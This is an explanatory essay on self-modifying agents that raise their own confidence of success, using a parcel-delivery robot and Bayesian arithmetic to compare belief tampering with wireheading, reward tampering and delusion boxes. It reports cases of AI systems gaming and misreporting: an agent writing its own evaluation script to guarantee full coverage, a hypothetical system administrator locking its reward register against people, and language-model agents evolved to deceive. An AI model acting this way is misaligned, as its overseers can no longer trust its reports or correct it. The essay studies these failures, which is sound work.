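# Self-modifying agents that make themselves believe their goals are achieved

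## What it means for an agent to edit its own confidence

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Chess programs, delivery robots and people are all agents. Few agents can check directly whether they have succeeded, so they rely on an internal estimate of how things stand, stored in neurons or computer memory. An agent that can edit what is stored there can therefore become confident of success either by bringing about the outcome or by changing the estimate.

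Researchers have mostly studied the second way alongside other failures, under names such as wireheading, self-delusion and reward tampering. The meanings of these names overlap, and a simple case helps to distinguish them.

### A parcel, a box and a poor sensor

In this example, a robot has to get one parcel into a box at a customer's gate. It tips the parcel down a chute, where the parcel sometimes jams, and it has no camera to detect this. Its only evidence comes from a cheap light sensor inside the box, which reports either "delivered" or "not delivered". Either report may be wrong, because a falling leaf can trip the sensor and a thin parcel can slip past the beam. After the report, the robot can drive on to its next job or turn back and try again, which takes extra time.

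The robot's goal is for the parcel to be in the box. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, which here could be 1 if the parcel is in the box and 0 if it is not. A reward is a number that some mechanism gives the agent as it runs, for instance one point whenever the sensor reports "delivered". *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats reward-seeking as a special case of having a utility function, in which utility equals the most recent reward. In the parcel example, the utility function depends on whether the parcel is in the box, while the reward depends on what the sensor reports. A policy is the rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far, such as "turn back if the chance of success is below nine in ten".

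That chance is a credence, the probability between 0 and 1 that the agent assigns to a claim. Before any report arrives, the robot has a prior credence, *p*, that a parcel it has just tipped out is in the box. It also has a trust parameter, *r*, which is the probability it assigns to a sensor report being correct. An update rule turns the old credence and the new report into a new credence. The standard rule is Bayes' rule. It moves credence toward whichever possibility made the report more likely, and moves it further when the source is more reliable. If *r* is one half, the sensor is no better than a coin toss, so the credence stays at *p*.

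All of this belongs to the robot's predictive model, which infers the state of the world and forecasts the effects of actions. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), the predictive model assigns probabilities to future observations using a "belief state" that summarises the past. The parcel robot's belief state can be a single number, its credence that the parcel is in the box. "Belief" here means only stored quantities like this and their effect on action, whether or not the robot is aware of anything.

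### The parts an agent could edit

Suppose now that the robot can write to its own memory and code. Several different edits would raise its confidence that the parcel has arrived:

- It could overwrite the stored credence, replacing 0.4 with 0.99.
- It could raise the prior, so that the next calculation starts from a rosier figure.
- It could change the trust parameter of a source. After a "delivered" report, a higher *r* gives a higher credence. After "not delivered" the robot would have to lower *r* instead.
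- It could change the weight that new evidence gets, for example by counting every "delivered" twice and every "not delivered" half.
- It could raise the estimate of its own competence: how rarely its chute jams, or how rarely its reasoning goes wrong.

If an agent overwrites a credence, the change lasts only until the next honest report corrects it, but rewriting the update rule also distorts how the agent interprets every later report. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) makes this distinction using a cleaning agent that earns more reward the tidier it believes the room to be. The agent might find the memory address that holds its belief and write in the most rewarding value, or it might replace the subroutine that forms beliefs with one that returns the most rewarding belief whatever the agent observes.

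The estimate of competence is the exception, because it can change without changing the belief it is about. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that has reached a conclusion about a security flaw in a software library. The part of the agent that judges its reasoning accepts a warning that the conclusion lacks support, but the agent still believes the conclusion. Epistemologists call this epistemic akrasia, by analogy with weakness of will. If an agent's judgment of its reasoning can differ from its beliefs in this way, then raising a robot's estimate of its own chute's reliability will raise its credence about the parcel only if the robot is designed to use the first number in calculating the second.

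*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into five editable parts: the space of hypotheses it can represent, its update algorithm, its memory, its reward or utility interface, and a layer that decides which edits to accept. Three of these are not in the list above. The reward or utility interface was left out because editing it need not change any belief. The other two, the hypothesis space and the layer that accepts edits, do affect confidence. An agent could remove "the parcel is jammed" from the hypotheses it can consider, after which no report could raise that possibility again. It could also loosen the test that proposed edits must pass, which changes no belief immediately but lets through later edits that will.

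Some changes of this kind are legitimate. If an engineer fits a better sensor, the robot should raise *r*, and the new value may be the same one a tampering robot would have picked. Belief tampering therefore has to be defined by the reason for the edit. It is a change to an agent's credences, update rule, trust parameters or predictive model that is made for the conclusion it produces rather than for its accuracy. One test is whether the same grounds would have led to the same edit if the edit had lowered the agent's confidence. The agent does not need a human-like motive. An edit counts as tampering if the process that selects edits, whether planning, training or trial and error, ranks them by the confidence they produce.

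### Four failures that resemble it

An agent can also change its goal. The parcel robot, which has already tipped the parcel down the chute, might rewrite its goal from "parcel in the box" to "parcel tipped down the chute". It would then score full marks with no change in its credence that the parcel is in the box. Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to reset its utility function to return 1 in every situation. The agent then has no reason to play well, though it can still tell a won game from a lost one. Their formal models let the agent rewrite its policy or its utility function but assume that its beliefs stay fixed, so their theorems do not directly cover the belief edits listed above.

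Changing the reward signal also leaves beliefs unchanged. If the robot's points are stored in a register, it can write a large number there and drive off, while its credence that the parcel is still in the chute remains accurate. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe a hypothetical automated system administrator that notices a variable in memory whose value tracks its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the system with its own secret key so that nobody can lower it. To do this well, the program needs accurate beliefs about computers and about the people who might interfere.

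Faking observations comes closer to editing confidence. The robot could tape a leaf across the beam so that the sensor always reports "delivered". *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents such interference as a function that maps the reward an agent ought to receive to the reward it observes. A sensor fixed to report 1 corresponds to a function that always returns 1. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give an example much like the parcel, in which a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. But a false reading does not have to produce a false belief. A robot that remembers taping the leaf, and whose update rule is intact, will treat the report as worthless and keep the credence it had. To be fooled, it would also have to erase the memory or go on trusting a sensor it has disabled. If it does either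 for the sake of the conclusion, it has tampered with a belief as well as faked an observation, and the tampering with the belief is what raises its confidence.

The last of the four is lying. The robot tells the customer that the parcel has arrived while planning a second trip. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it observes the claim to be true and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. On this account, a deceiver must not itself act as though the falsehood were true. The robot meets this condition because it plans to go back. If it reported the delivery and drove on instead, it might be mistaken, self-deceived or indifferent to the parcel, and an experimenter would have to vary what it observes to find out which.

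Lying and self-deception can overlap in practice. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents evolved under different kinds of guidance, then judged which of their own statements had been deceptive. Their answers were compared with those of a separate auditing agent. Agents evolved neutrally or toward honesty identified all of their deceptions, while those evolved to deceive identified 67 per cent when built on Gemini and 70 per cent when built on Qwen. The paper interprets the drop as rationalisation. That may be right, but the agents evolved to deceive might also have been lying about their deceptions, and self-reports alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

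### Believed value and true value

Because success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the parcel robot's expected utility equals its credence that the parcel is in the box. If an edit raises that credence from 0.8 to 0.99, the expected utility the robot calculates also rises to 0.99, although the parcel has not moved. The believed value is how well the goal is being met according to the agent's credences after an edit. The true value is how well the goal is actually being met, which is 0 for a jammed parcel.

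In general, Everitt and Hutter define the value of a policy as the average utility it would earn under ξ, the agent's own probability distribution over ways the world might be. Replacing ξ with μ, the actual environment, gives how well the policy really does at the agent's goal. They reserve "true value" for a quantity that also replaces the agent's utility function with its designer's. In the parcel case, the robot and its designer have the same utility function, so the second replacement changes nothing, and the whole gap between the value under ξ and the true value comes from the difference between ξ and μ.

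A gap between an agent's confidence and its accuracy is not by itself a sign of tampering. *Forage V2* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents that collect information, cites an agent that reported 100 per cent coverage when it had found only 15.9 per cent of what existed. It had mistaken everything it had found for everything there was. This looks like a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, and explaining it doesn't require supposing that the agent adjusted anything to get the answer it wanted. Another configuration in the paper is closer to an agent editing its own confidence, because the planning agent wrote its own evaluation script, which guaranteed a coverage of at least 100 per cent whatever the agent had collected.

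Whether an agent prefers the believed value to the true one depends on which beliefs it uses to judge an edit. Suppose a parcel robot has a credence of 0.4 in a successful delivery and could edit that figure to 0.99. Under current-belief evaluation, the agent judges a proposed change by the beliefs and goals it holds before making it. The robot would then see the edit as harmful, because it does nothing for the parcel and would make the robot drive on when it would otherwise have turned back. Under future-belief evaluation, the agent uses the beliefs it will hold after the change, so the robot would rate the edit very highly, even though the delivery and the utility function are the same in both calculations.

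The objective can also favour the edit. With a belief-based reward, the designer computes the reward from the agent's internal estimate of the world instead of from raw observations. The parcel robot then gains nothing directly from taping a leaf over the sensor, but it is rewarded for a high credence, however that credence arose. Whether it would edit its credence to get this reward again depends on which beliefs it uses to predict the reward. We therefore need to work out under which objectives, and which ways of evaluating an edit, an agent gains by raising its believed value at the expense of the true one.

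### Where the worry came from

The word "wireheading" goes back to rat experiments that Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir of the psychologist who led them, reprints Olds's own account. An electrode had missed its target in one rat's brain, and the animal kept returning to the corner where it had received a mild current. The experimenters later withheld food from it for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It stopped there every time and never went on to the food.

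In AI, the term now covers any case of raising the measure of success instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. The rat's behavior was closer to changing a reward signal than to changing a belief. Nothing in the account suggests that it believed it had eaten. In a later test, the rat pressed a lever to stimulate itself. When the experimenter switched off the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, which is roughly what an animal would do if its expectations still followed the facts.

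The worry about machines took shape around 2008, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently capable systems would try to protect their utility functions from modification. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) adds that they would also protect the systems that measure utility from corruption. In a talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot is told to make the register as large as possible, it may simply increment the register. His remedy was to state the utility function in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. This deals with the register, but it is less clear that it deals with beliefs. An agent with a goal about the world still has to consult an estimate of the world to tell how it is doing, and the remedy does not specify whether it should use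 the estimate from before or after an edit. Later work gave such cases a mathematical form. For example, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control its own observations, as a formalisation of wireheading.

Evidence on agents that edit their own beliefs is uneven. Probability arithmetic can be used to calculate exactly how far a given edit moves a credence, but not whether any agent would make it. Proofs about idealised agents and logical results on when a reasoner can trust its own later conclusions do address what an agent would choose, but only under their stated assumptions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that a causal diagram can show that an agent has no incentive to interfere with some part of itself, but never that it has one. Studies of people who hold comforting beliefs, tests of language models that grade their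 own work, and observations of software that rewrites itself involve real behaviour, but their subjects only partly resemble the idealised agent. Direct demonstrations are scarce. Majha and colleagues listed six ways for an agent to interfere with its own workings and simulated the four that corrupt rewards or observations. They described the other two, which edit the stored belief and the rule that updates it, but did not simulate them.

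## How changing a trust parameter raises confidence

With a single number as its belief state, the parcel robot is simple enough for us to calculate what each edit does. Suppose its chute jams half the time, which makes its prior, *p*, 0.5. The light sensor in the box is right 60 per cent of the time, both when the parcel is there and when it isn't, so an honest robot sets its trust parameter, *r*, to 0.6. Bayes' rule then gives:

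- after "delivered": *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6
- after "not delivered": *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4

The numerator is the probability that the parcel is in the box and the sensor gives that report. The denominator is the numerator plus the probability that the parcel is jammed and the sensor gives the same report. Each report comes up half the time, so the robot's average later credence is 0.5, the same as its initial credence.

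### Why an honest agent cannot expect to become more confident

The average comes out the same for any prior and any sensor. Write H for "the parcel is in the box", D for a "delivered" report and N for "not delivered". To get the average later credence, multiply the credence after each report by the probability of that report and add:

P(H | D) P(D) + P(H | N) P(N) = P(H and D) + P(H and N) = P(H)

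The first equality holds by the definition of conditional probability, P(H | D) = P(H and D) / P(D). The second holds because a parcel in the box always comes with exactly one of the two reports. More kinds of report would add terms to the sum without changing the total.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, named this result in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches take care to appear virtuous. Both findings can't raise an accuser's credence, because the average later credence would then be higher than the starting one, which the equation rules out. If one finding counts for guilt, the other must count against it. The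 expected rise and fall in credence must also balance, so an agent that is nearly sure of success can gain only a little confidence from the good news it expects and must lose a lot from bad news it doesn't expect.

Conservation of expected evidence applies to a fixed claim. If the robot goes back and delivers a second parcel, its credence that there is a parcel in the box rises, as it should, because the robot has changed what is in the box. The result means only that the robot can't expect looking to raise its confidence on average. Its confidence can still rise on a particular occasion, as it does whenever the sensor reports "delivered".

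The philosopher Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that nobody can deliberately bias an inquiry while aware of the bias, though people often feel that they can do it by choosing whom to ask. He considers someone who wants to believe that his colleagues like him and so talks only to those likely to be kind. Because this person already expects kind words, hearing them raises his confidence only a little, and a lukewarm answer lowers it more than one from a stranger would. Salow's argument is closely related to the reflection principle, under which an agent's present credence should match the average of the credences it expects to hold later.

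Salow sets aside three effective ways of changing one's future opinions. A person can exploit a known flaw in his own reasoning, for instance by printing the arguments for a claim in a handsome font and the arguments against it in Comic Sans. He can change the standards by which he assesses evidence. Or he can forget something relevant, as when he asks a friend to tell him in a year that he is popular and then forgets having asked. Salow excludes flawed reasoning and changed standards because they don't bias the evidence itself. He excludes forgetting because it works only if the person at some point lacks important information about what is going on, and so is no longer aware of the bias. But a self-modifying agent may be able to do all three by writing to its memory, and changing its standards can be as simple as setting a new value of *r*.

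The proof also assumes that the agent can tell which report it has received. Salow illustrates what could go wrong without this assumption. Suppose the man asks a well-informed friend to paint a white wall red if he is popular, and to shine a red light on it if he isn't. On some theories of evidence, seeing a red wall in good light gives conclusive evidence that it is red, while seeing the lit white wall gives only evidence that it looks red. The man could then gain evidence of his popularity by looking, without risking evidence against it. Salow thinks this is absurd and concludes that an agent's evidence must always establish what its evidence is. He grants that some readers will keep the theory of evidence and accept biased inquiry instead. The dispute matters less for the parcel robot, whose evidence is a string in memory that it can read.

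A similar guarantee exists for agents that learn their goals. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns its reward function while already pursuing it. Such an agent might steer the learning toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy, much as a robot might word a question so that the customer agrees to have a parcel left at the gate. They call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent cannot steer it this way, and "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

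### Trusting good news more than bad

Now let the robot edit its trust parameter after it sees the report. If the report is "delivered", it sets *r* to 0.95. If the report is "not delivered", it sets *r* to 0.5, which treats the sensor as a coin toss. Its credence becomes 0.95 in the good case and stays at 0.5 in the bad case. The sensor and the chute are as they were, so each report still comes up half the time, and the average later credence is

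(0.5 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.725

The chance that the parcel is in the box is still 0.5. The robot's confidence has risen by 0.225 on average, and no report can now make it less confident than it was at the start.

The proof does not apply after the edit because the robot uses two incompatible descriptions of one sensor. After "delivered", it calculates as if a parcel in the box produces that report 95 per cent of the time. After "not delivered", it calculates as if a parcel in the box produces "not delivered" 50 per cent of the time. These two figures should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 145. For a jammed parcel the figures are 5 and 50, which add up to 55. As a result, P(H and D) and P(H and N), which should add up to the prior of 0.5, add up to 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725.

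A sensor's two reports can have different error rates, so "delivered" may rightly move the robot's credence further than "not delivered" does. But "delivered" must then be the rarer report. If the right credences were 0.95 after "delivered" and 0.49 after "not delivered", the robot should see "delivered" only about 2 per cent of the time, because the two credences average to the prior of 0.5 only at that frequency. The tampering robot treats "delivered" as strong evidence but still sees it half the time.

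Each half of this edit might look reasonable alone. A thin parcel can slip past the beam, so there is a reason to doubt a "not delivered" reading. There is also a reason to doubt "delivered", because a leaf can trip the beam. If the robot checks for thin parcels only after a "not delivered" reading and never checks for leaves after a "delivered" one, it ends up with two values of *r* without having stored a false statement about the sensor.

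### Why trusting every report too much can also work

A designer could block that edit by making the robot use one value of *r* for both reports. This is enough when the prior is 0.5. If the robot sets *r* to 0.95, its credence becomes 0.95 or 0.05, depending on the report, and its average credence is again 0.5.

With a prior of 0.3 it isn't enough. Suppose the chute jams seven times in ten and the robot knows this. The sensor, still right 60 per cent of the time, now reports "delivered" with probability (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.46. If the robot has set *r* to 0.95 for every report, its credence is 0.285 / 0.32 = 0.89 after "delivered" and 0.015 / 0.68 = 0.02 after "not delivered". The average is

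(0.46 × 0.89) + (0.54 × 0.02) ≈ 0.42

So the average later credence has risen from 0.3 to about 0.42, although the robot treats good and bad news alike and its model of the sensor is coherent. Under that model, the robot obeys conservation of expected evidence. A sensor that was right 95 per cent of the time would report "delivered" with probability 0.32, and weighting the robot's two later credences by 0.32 and 0.68 gives 0.3. But the reports come from the real sensor, which is wrong more often than the model assumes. Since most parcels are jammed, most of its errors are false reports of "delivered". The robot therefore gets more good news than its model predicts, and believes nearly all of it.

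If *q* is the sensor's actual reliability, the change in the average works out as

average later credence − *p* = (*r* − *q*)(1 − 2*p*)(*c*₁ − *c*₂)

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the credences after "delivered" and "not delivered". In the example this is 0.35 × 0.4 × 0.87, or about 0.12. The middle factor determines the direction. Too much trust raises the average when the prior is below one half, leaves it alone at one half, and lowers it above one half. A robot with a prior of 0.7 would fall to an average of 0.58 by the same edit. It could gain by trusting its sensor slightly too little, but never by more than about 0.002. A uniform edit of this kind therefore appeals mainly to an agent that expects to fail.

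| Prior | Trust after "delivered" | Trust after "not delivered" | Later credences | Average | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 or 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 or 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.39 or 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 or 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 or 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.7 |

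An engineer who simply overestimated the sensor would give the robot the same credences without any tampering.

The robot with a prior of 0.3 could catch the mistake by counting "delivered" reports. It expects about 32 in a hundred parcels and will see about 46, a gap of three standard deviations. With a prior of 0.5, counting wouldn't help, because a good sensor and a poor one both report "delivered" half the time. Somebody would have to open some boxes to find the mistake.

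### What the edit costs in action

So far the robot has only held credences. Now suppose it can choose to go back and make a second delivery, which always succeeds but takes time. A parcel in the box is worth 1 and the lost time subtracts 0.52, so going back is worth 0.48 for certain. The value of driving on equals the probability that the first parcel arrived.

With the prior back at 0.5, the honest robot drives on after "delivered", because 0.6 is more than 0.48, and goes back after "not delivered", because 0.4 is less. On average it gets

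(0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.48) = 0.54

The robot that trusts good news at 0.95 and bad news at 0.5 never has a credence below 0.5, so it never goes back. It gets 0.50 on average but believes it gets 0.725. A robot with no sensor would also drive on every time and get 0.50. The sensor raised the honest robot's average by 0.04, and the edit removes that entire gain.

How much the edit lowers the robot's average payoff depends on what the second delivery is worth. If it were worth 0.3, neither robot would ever go back, and if it were worth 0.55, both would go back after bad news and drive on after good news, so in either case the edit would make no difference. But if it were worth 0.9, the honest robot would always go back and get 0.9, while the edited one would drive on after every "delivered" report, be right only 60 per cent of the time, and average 0.75. The edit does harm only when it moves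 a credence past the point at which the best action changes. A tampered trust parameter can therefore be harmless for a long time and become harmful when the payoffs change.

The uniform edit similarly lowers the robot's average result. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and going back to make a second delivery is worth 0.48. The honest robot always goes back, because its credence that the first delivery succeeded stays below 0.48 whichever report it gets, so it averages 0.48. The robot that trusts every report at 0.95 drives on after "delivered", when the real chance that the delivery succeeded is 0.39. It expects to average 0.67 but actually averages 0.44.

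A robot can calculate these values before it edits anything. Under current-belief evaluation, it compares 0.54 with 0.50 and leaves the trust parameter alone, while under future-belief evaluation, it compares 0.54 with 0.725 and changes the parameter. Its later records will appear to support the choice unless someone checks the boxes and scores its credences, for example with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best average score when they report what the evidence supports.

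### Choosing which evidence to gather

An agent can make itself satisfied more often without changing its update rule or its trust parameters. Conservation of expected evidence fixes the average of its later credences but not their spread, and the spread matters if the agent only needs its credence to reach some threshold.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work this out for two people in *Bayesian Persuasion*. A judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and will convict if this rises to 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. He chooses what investigation to run, the judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result. If the investigation always reveals whether the defendant is guilty, the judge convicts 30 per cent of the time. He can raise this to 60 per cent with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven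 innocent ones. An incriminating result then has probability 0.3 + (0.7 × 3/7) = 0.6, and half of that comes from guilty defendants, so the judge's credence is exactly 0.5 and she convicts. After the other result she is certain of innocence. Her average credence is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.3, which equals her credence before the investigation, as it has to.

The same agent could both choose the information and update on it. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their problem is closely related to economic models in which people care directly about their beliefs and choose what information to obtain. Suppose the parcel robot starts with a credence of 0.3 that the parcel is in the box, and counts a job as done once its credence reaches 0.5. It can fit the box with a perfect camera, or with a detector that always fires when the parcel is there and also fires in three out of seven jams. The robot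 will count the job as done 30 per cent of the time with the camera and 60 per cent with the detector, even though it knows how the detector works and updates on it correctly.

If the prior is *p* and the threshold is *t*, the robot can be satisfied with probability at most *p*/*t*. Each time it is satisfied, its credence is at least *t*, and its other credences can't fall below zero, so a higher probability would push its average credence above *p*. With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the limit is 0.6, which the detector reaches. With a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is about 0.56, barely more than the 0.5 the robot would get from the camera. The trick therefore helps most when the threshold is low.

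The robot's gain also depends on the threshold. If satisfaction instead equals credence, every test yields the same average satisfaction, and the robot gains nothing by choosing among them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that the persuader should reveal everything if the payoff curves upward as the credence rises, and nothing if it curves downward. On this account, an agent that minds bad news more than it enjoys good news would avoid testing altogether.

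The same thing can happen when an agent chooses when to stop inquiring. Salow borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in which someone wants only to have support of at least 0.9 for the claim that he is popular, and keeps inquiring until he first has it. In the parcel case, suppose the robot starts at a credence of 0.5 and reads its sensor repeatedly, with independent errors. Its credence passes 0.9 when "delivered" reports outnumber "not delivered" reports by six. If the parcel is there, this eventually happens. If the parcel is jammed, it happens with probability (2/3)⁶, or about 0.09. The robot therefore stops satisfied 54 per cent of the time, at a credence of 0.92, and 0.54 × 0.92 is about 0.5, its starting credence. In the remaining runs it keeps reading forever while its credence sinks toward zero. A robot that gave up at some point would be satisfied a little less often.

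Some stopping rules look more biased than they are. Salow imagines tossing a coin that is either fair or weighted toward heads, and stopping as soon as heads are ahead. Heads are certain to get ahead eventually, but this doesn't guarantee the tosser evidence of a weighted coin. If it takes 50 heads and 49 tails, the result favours a fair coin, because a weighted one would probably have pulled ahead sooner.

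Choosing evidence is not belief tampering as defined here, since the agent doesn't change how it forms beliefs. Its beliefs also stay calibrated, because half of the parcels that the detector leaves at a credence of 0.5 are in the box. But the robot misses useful information. If going back is worth 0.5, the robot averages 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65 with the camera but only 0.5 with the detector, the same as if it went back every time without looking. Similarly, the judge decides correctly 70 per cent of the time with the prosecutor's investigation, the same as if she acquitted everyone without one.

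### Counting one's own output as evidence

Bayes' rule is easier to apply repeatedly with odds. A prior of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and each "delivered" from a sensor that is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. After one report the odds are 1.5 to 1, a credence of 0.6. After three they are 3.375 to 1, a credence of 0.77. The credence of 0.77 is correct if three sensors that err independently have each reported "delivered", but too high if the robot has received one report three times, say from the sensor, a log of the sensor and a summary of the log.

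Counting every report three times has the same effect as setting *r* to 0.77, so the formula for uniform edits applies. With a prior of 0.5, the robot's credence becomes 0.77 after good news and 0.23 after bad news, and the average stays at 0.5. With a prior of 0.3, the average rises to 0.33. If the robot triple-counts only good news, a prior of 0.5 becomes 0.77 after good news and 0.4 after bad news, for an average of 0.59.

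The robot may also make the copies itself. Suppose it logs its best guess, later reads the entry as if it came from a second, equally reliable sensor, updates its confidence, and logs its new best guess. After one initial "delivered" report, ten rounds raise its confidence in delivery from 0.6 to 0.99; after one initial "not delivered" report, they lower it from 0.4 to 0.01. The loop makes the robot more confident in its first conclusion, even if that conclusion is that it failed. Raising its confidence in success regardless of the first report would require a separate bias towards good news.

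Training data can lead a model that learns by imitation to treat its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a series and can act by carrying out the actions they predict. In its smallest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records of these games, which don't show what the expert knew. It correctly learns that if the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. When the model has to play, it has no information about where the prize is and picks a box at random. It then treats its own pick as it would treat the expert's, so its credence that the box contains the prize rises from 0.5 to 1, while the true chance remains 0.5.

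Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion. It makes the model confident of success in particular because the expert always succeeded, so every choice in the records was followed by a prize. This isn't tampering, because the model hasn't selected anything in order to reach a comforting conclusion. But an agent that applies an ordinary update rule to the wrong kind of input can become certain of success before it has received any evidence from the world.

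To fix this, Ortega and colleagues treat the model's own actions as interventions. In Bayes' rule, an expert's choice of box 1 counts as evidence because the expert would be more likely to choose box 1 if the prize were there. The model's own random choice is equally likely wherever the prize is, so that factor cancels and the credence stays at 0.5. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. Ortega and colleagues compare this treatment of actions to the copy of each movement command that the brain sends to its sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

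To apply the remedy, an agent has to know what its actions cause. If somebody placed the prize according to which box the model chose, the model would be right to be certain. A second delivery by the parcel robot does put a parcel in the box, but an entry in its log does not, so the robot needs a correct causal model to update on the delivery and ignore the log entry. An agent that can edit its predictive model could also remove this distinction from it.

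Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe how the same thing could happen in a language model. In their example, a model is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell" without being sure. The guess then becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next words. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who the author was, so the model may infer that Maxwell did write the paper and go on to defend the guess. Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model trained on more of the same data would have the same problem, because the model already predicts the data correctly and the data leave out what the writers could see.

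Douglas and colleagues tested a small version with a padlock game. The models learned from recorded games by players who knew the combination and always opened the lock on the first try. Some digits of the code never changed, and others were random in each game. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* illustrates the game with an agent that sets the fixed digits correctly, guesses the rest, and acts as if it had solved the lock. Further training on the models' own games reduced the delusion, and they prove that it disappears with enough rounds of such training. This works because those games include wrong guesses that left the padlock closed, so having made a guess no longer predicts that the padlock will open.

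## Formal models of agents that can rewrite themselves

The parcel robot calculation shows what the robot would lose by editing its confidence. Whether an agent would make such an edit depends on how it compares its options, and several researchers have analysed this choice for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. These agents make no reasoning errors, so a bad choice must come from their objective or from how they evaluate the future. The main results are about agents that corrupt their observations, goals or policies, so applying them to beliefs takes an extra step.

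### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, begin with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future utility. Ring and Orseau place a device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. At every step, the agent outputs an action and a short program. The box runs the program on the observation that results from the action, and the agent receives the output. The initial program passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always outputs "delivered".

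Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what counts as success:

- The reward-seeking agent's utility is the reward contained in its latest observation.
- The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations satisfy some goal, and every extra step it takes halves the amount.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 each time it predicts its next observation correctly.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to have ruled out as many possible environments as it can by some distant date.

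The reward-seeking agent will set the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Bill Hibbard restates the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* as a comparison of two values. Let *P* be the agent's credence that the box exists, and let *r̄* be the average reward, below 1, that it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Then:

- value of using the box ≥ *P*
- value of leaving it alone ≤ *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*)

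Using the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. The upper limit on the reward for leaving it alone assumes a perfect reward of 1 in any world without a box. Exploration can still bring *P*, the agent's credence that the box exists, as close to 1 as necessary. The expected reward then approaches 1 for using the box and *r̄*, the average reward the agent expects without using it, for leaving it alone. Ring and Orseau calculate that the agent will be using the box by the time *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*), which is two thirds for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5.

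The goal-seeking agent uses the box as a shortcut. Suppose the parcel robot needs four steps to get a genuine "delivered" report and one step to fake it. The genuine report is then worth 1/16 and the fake one 1/2, so the robot will use the box once its credence that the box exists exceeds 1/8. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations trivially predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use, because it can't learn anything about the world behind the box from output it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all of this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and Hibbard comments that the arguments are not complete proofs.

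An agent can use the box without forming a false belief. The reward-seeking agent replaces only its reward and can still follow events in the world, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite what they observe, so they can't detect new events. A goal-seeking robot that programs the box to show "delivered" succeeds by its own measure because its utility function depends on reports rather than on parcels.

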